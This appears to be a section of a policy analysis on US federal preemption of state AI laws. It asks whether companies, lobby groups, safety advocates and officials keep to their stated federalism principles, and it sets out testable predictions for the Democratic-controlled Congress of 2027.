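### Whether each side keeps to its principle

One way to test a stated belief about federalism is to see whether people still hold it when it no longer helps them. If the belief is sincere, someone who told the states to leave AI to Congress should later support a serious federal law, and someone who defended state authority should still defend it when Congress offers strong rules.

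OpenAI's record on federal regulation is mixed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the company openly favored licensing powerful models in 2023. It asked California to defer to Washington in 2024 and called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. But in 2025 it backed the moratorium, which came without federal rules. A company that sincerely wanted federal regulation should have objected to that omission.

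CCIA does less well. Schruers said in December 2026 that preemption for its own sake was not the goal, but in May 2025 Wagener had urged Congress to pass the moratorium, and he didn't ask for federal safety rules in return in either of his two estimates. Schruers has since said that lawmakers must define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested relying on established international standards. His position could be the start of a workable federal rule or a way to postpone one, and CCIA's response to a revised FRONTIER Act will help show which.

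Others in the coalition never promised federal rules. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, told TechCrunch in the article BusinessGhana reprinted that his group supports preemption without new federal protections for AI consumers, because existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough. Thierer's plan would have restrained both federal and state regulation. Both men are consistent, but they mainly want few new AI rules and care less about which level of government refrains from making them.

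Safety advocates also care more about the content of the rules than about who makes them. Wiener said in 2024 that he would love a single federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the safety group that Roll Call quoted on the June 2026 draft both raised objections that Congress could meet by amending the bills.

Many of them would therefore probably accept a federal ceiling on catastrophic risk if the rules were strict and already working. No bill has yet offered that, so nobody has had to choose. They could also refuse without hypocrisy. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary decides whether to suspend a dangerous model. An advocate who doesn't trust the administration to use that power has good reason to keep state attorneys general as a backup.

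Rebecca Kern, a reporter for The Capitol Forum, expects that Democrats could demand stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting this year's concessions, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such a shift would suggest that their position depends partly on party control, since a party acting only on principle would ask for the same terms before and after an election.

The most credible believers in state authority are officials who opposed their own party, such as the Republican governors and Fiefia. But the governors were also protecting their own powers and broadband money. Fiefia has a better claim to sincerity because he would leave part of the issue he works on, catastrophic risks that cross state lines, to the federal government. Maria Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee staff complained in *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that the moratorium would replace state laws "with nothing". She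 has since proposed enforceable federal standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Those proposals are consistent with her staff's complaint, but they don't show whether she would let strong federal rules override state ones.

### What each account predicts for the next Congress

The Congress that meets on January 3, 2027 will be a better test of the party-control explanation than the last two years were, because party control will change while the firms, the state laws and the president stay the same. The change also had causes besides AI. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the Senate result to voters' frustration with Trump.

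| Account | What it predicts for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Countermovement | A strong Democratic safety bill draws new opposing groups and money, even if the bill is cheap to comply with | Accelerationist groups accept strict federal rules in exchange for preemption |
| Business lobbying | Leading developers support strict federal rules that replace costlier state ones | They reject an affordable national law or keep fighting cheap state laws |
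| Party control | The preemption coalition moves its main effort from Congress to the White House, agencies and courts; safety advocates move toward Congress | The coalition's largest new campaign is for a bill in Congress |
| Belief about federalism | Supporters of one national rule back a strict one written by Democrats; defenders of state authority oppose it | Either group changes position because the other party is in charge |

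The study of lobbying reports gives some guidance on how large a shift to expect. Its finding about political distance suggests more lobbying of the executive branch. Its finding about a split Congress doesn't apply, because Democrats will control both chambers. The study also found that when the public cares more about an issue, the groups with the most lobbyists become more likely to lobby Congress alone. For a rich industry under public scrutiny, political distance and public attention therefore have opposite effects.

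A rise in lobbying for preemption would refute the party account, but a rise in total lobbying would not, because companies will have to respond to other demands from members of Congress even if they have given up on preemption. Lori Trahan, for example, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make developers liable when their AI causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person, and it would leave state laws in place. House Democrats have also asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of discovering them.

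A strict federal bill that barred states from going further would best distinguish these explanations. Large developers might support it to escape state rules, while accelerationist groups would oppose it because it contains the duties they object to. Sincere believers in a national standard would support it, and sincere defenders of state authority would not. The National Law Review points out that most Democratic proposals let states go further, so Congress may never vote on such a bill. A bill that set only a minimum standard would be a much poorer test, because companies and believers in one national rule would both dislike it for leaving the patchwork of state laws in place.

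The drone study suggests another test, which could resolve a question that Yue and Wang's measure could not: whether firms look for a government that differs politically from the one regulating them or only for Republicans. Companies facing lawsuits or strict laws in Republican states such as Florida should now ask a Democratic Congress for relief if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is. Lobbying reports for the first three months of 2027 are due in April.
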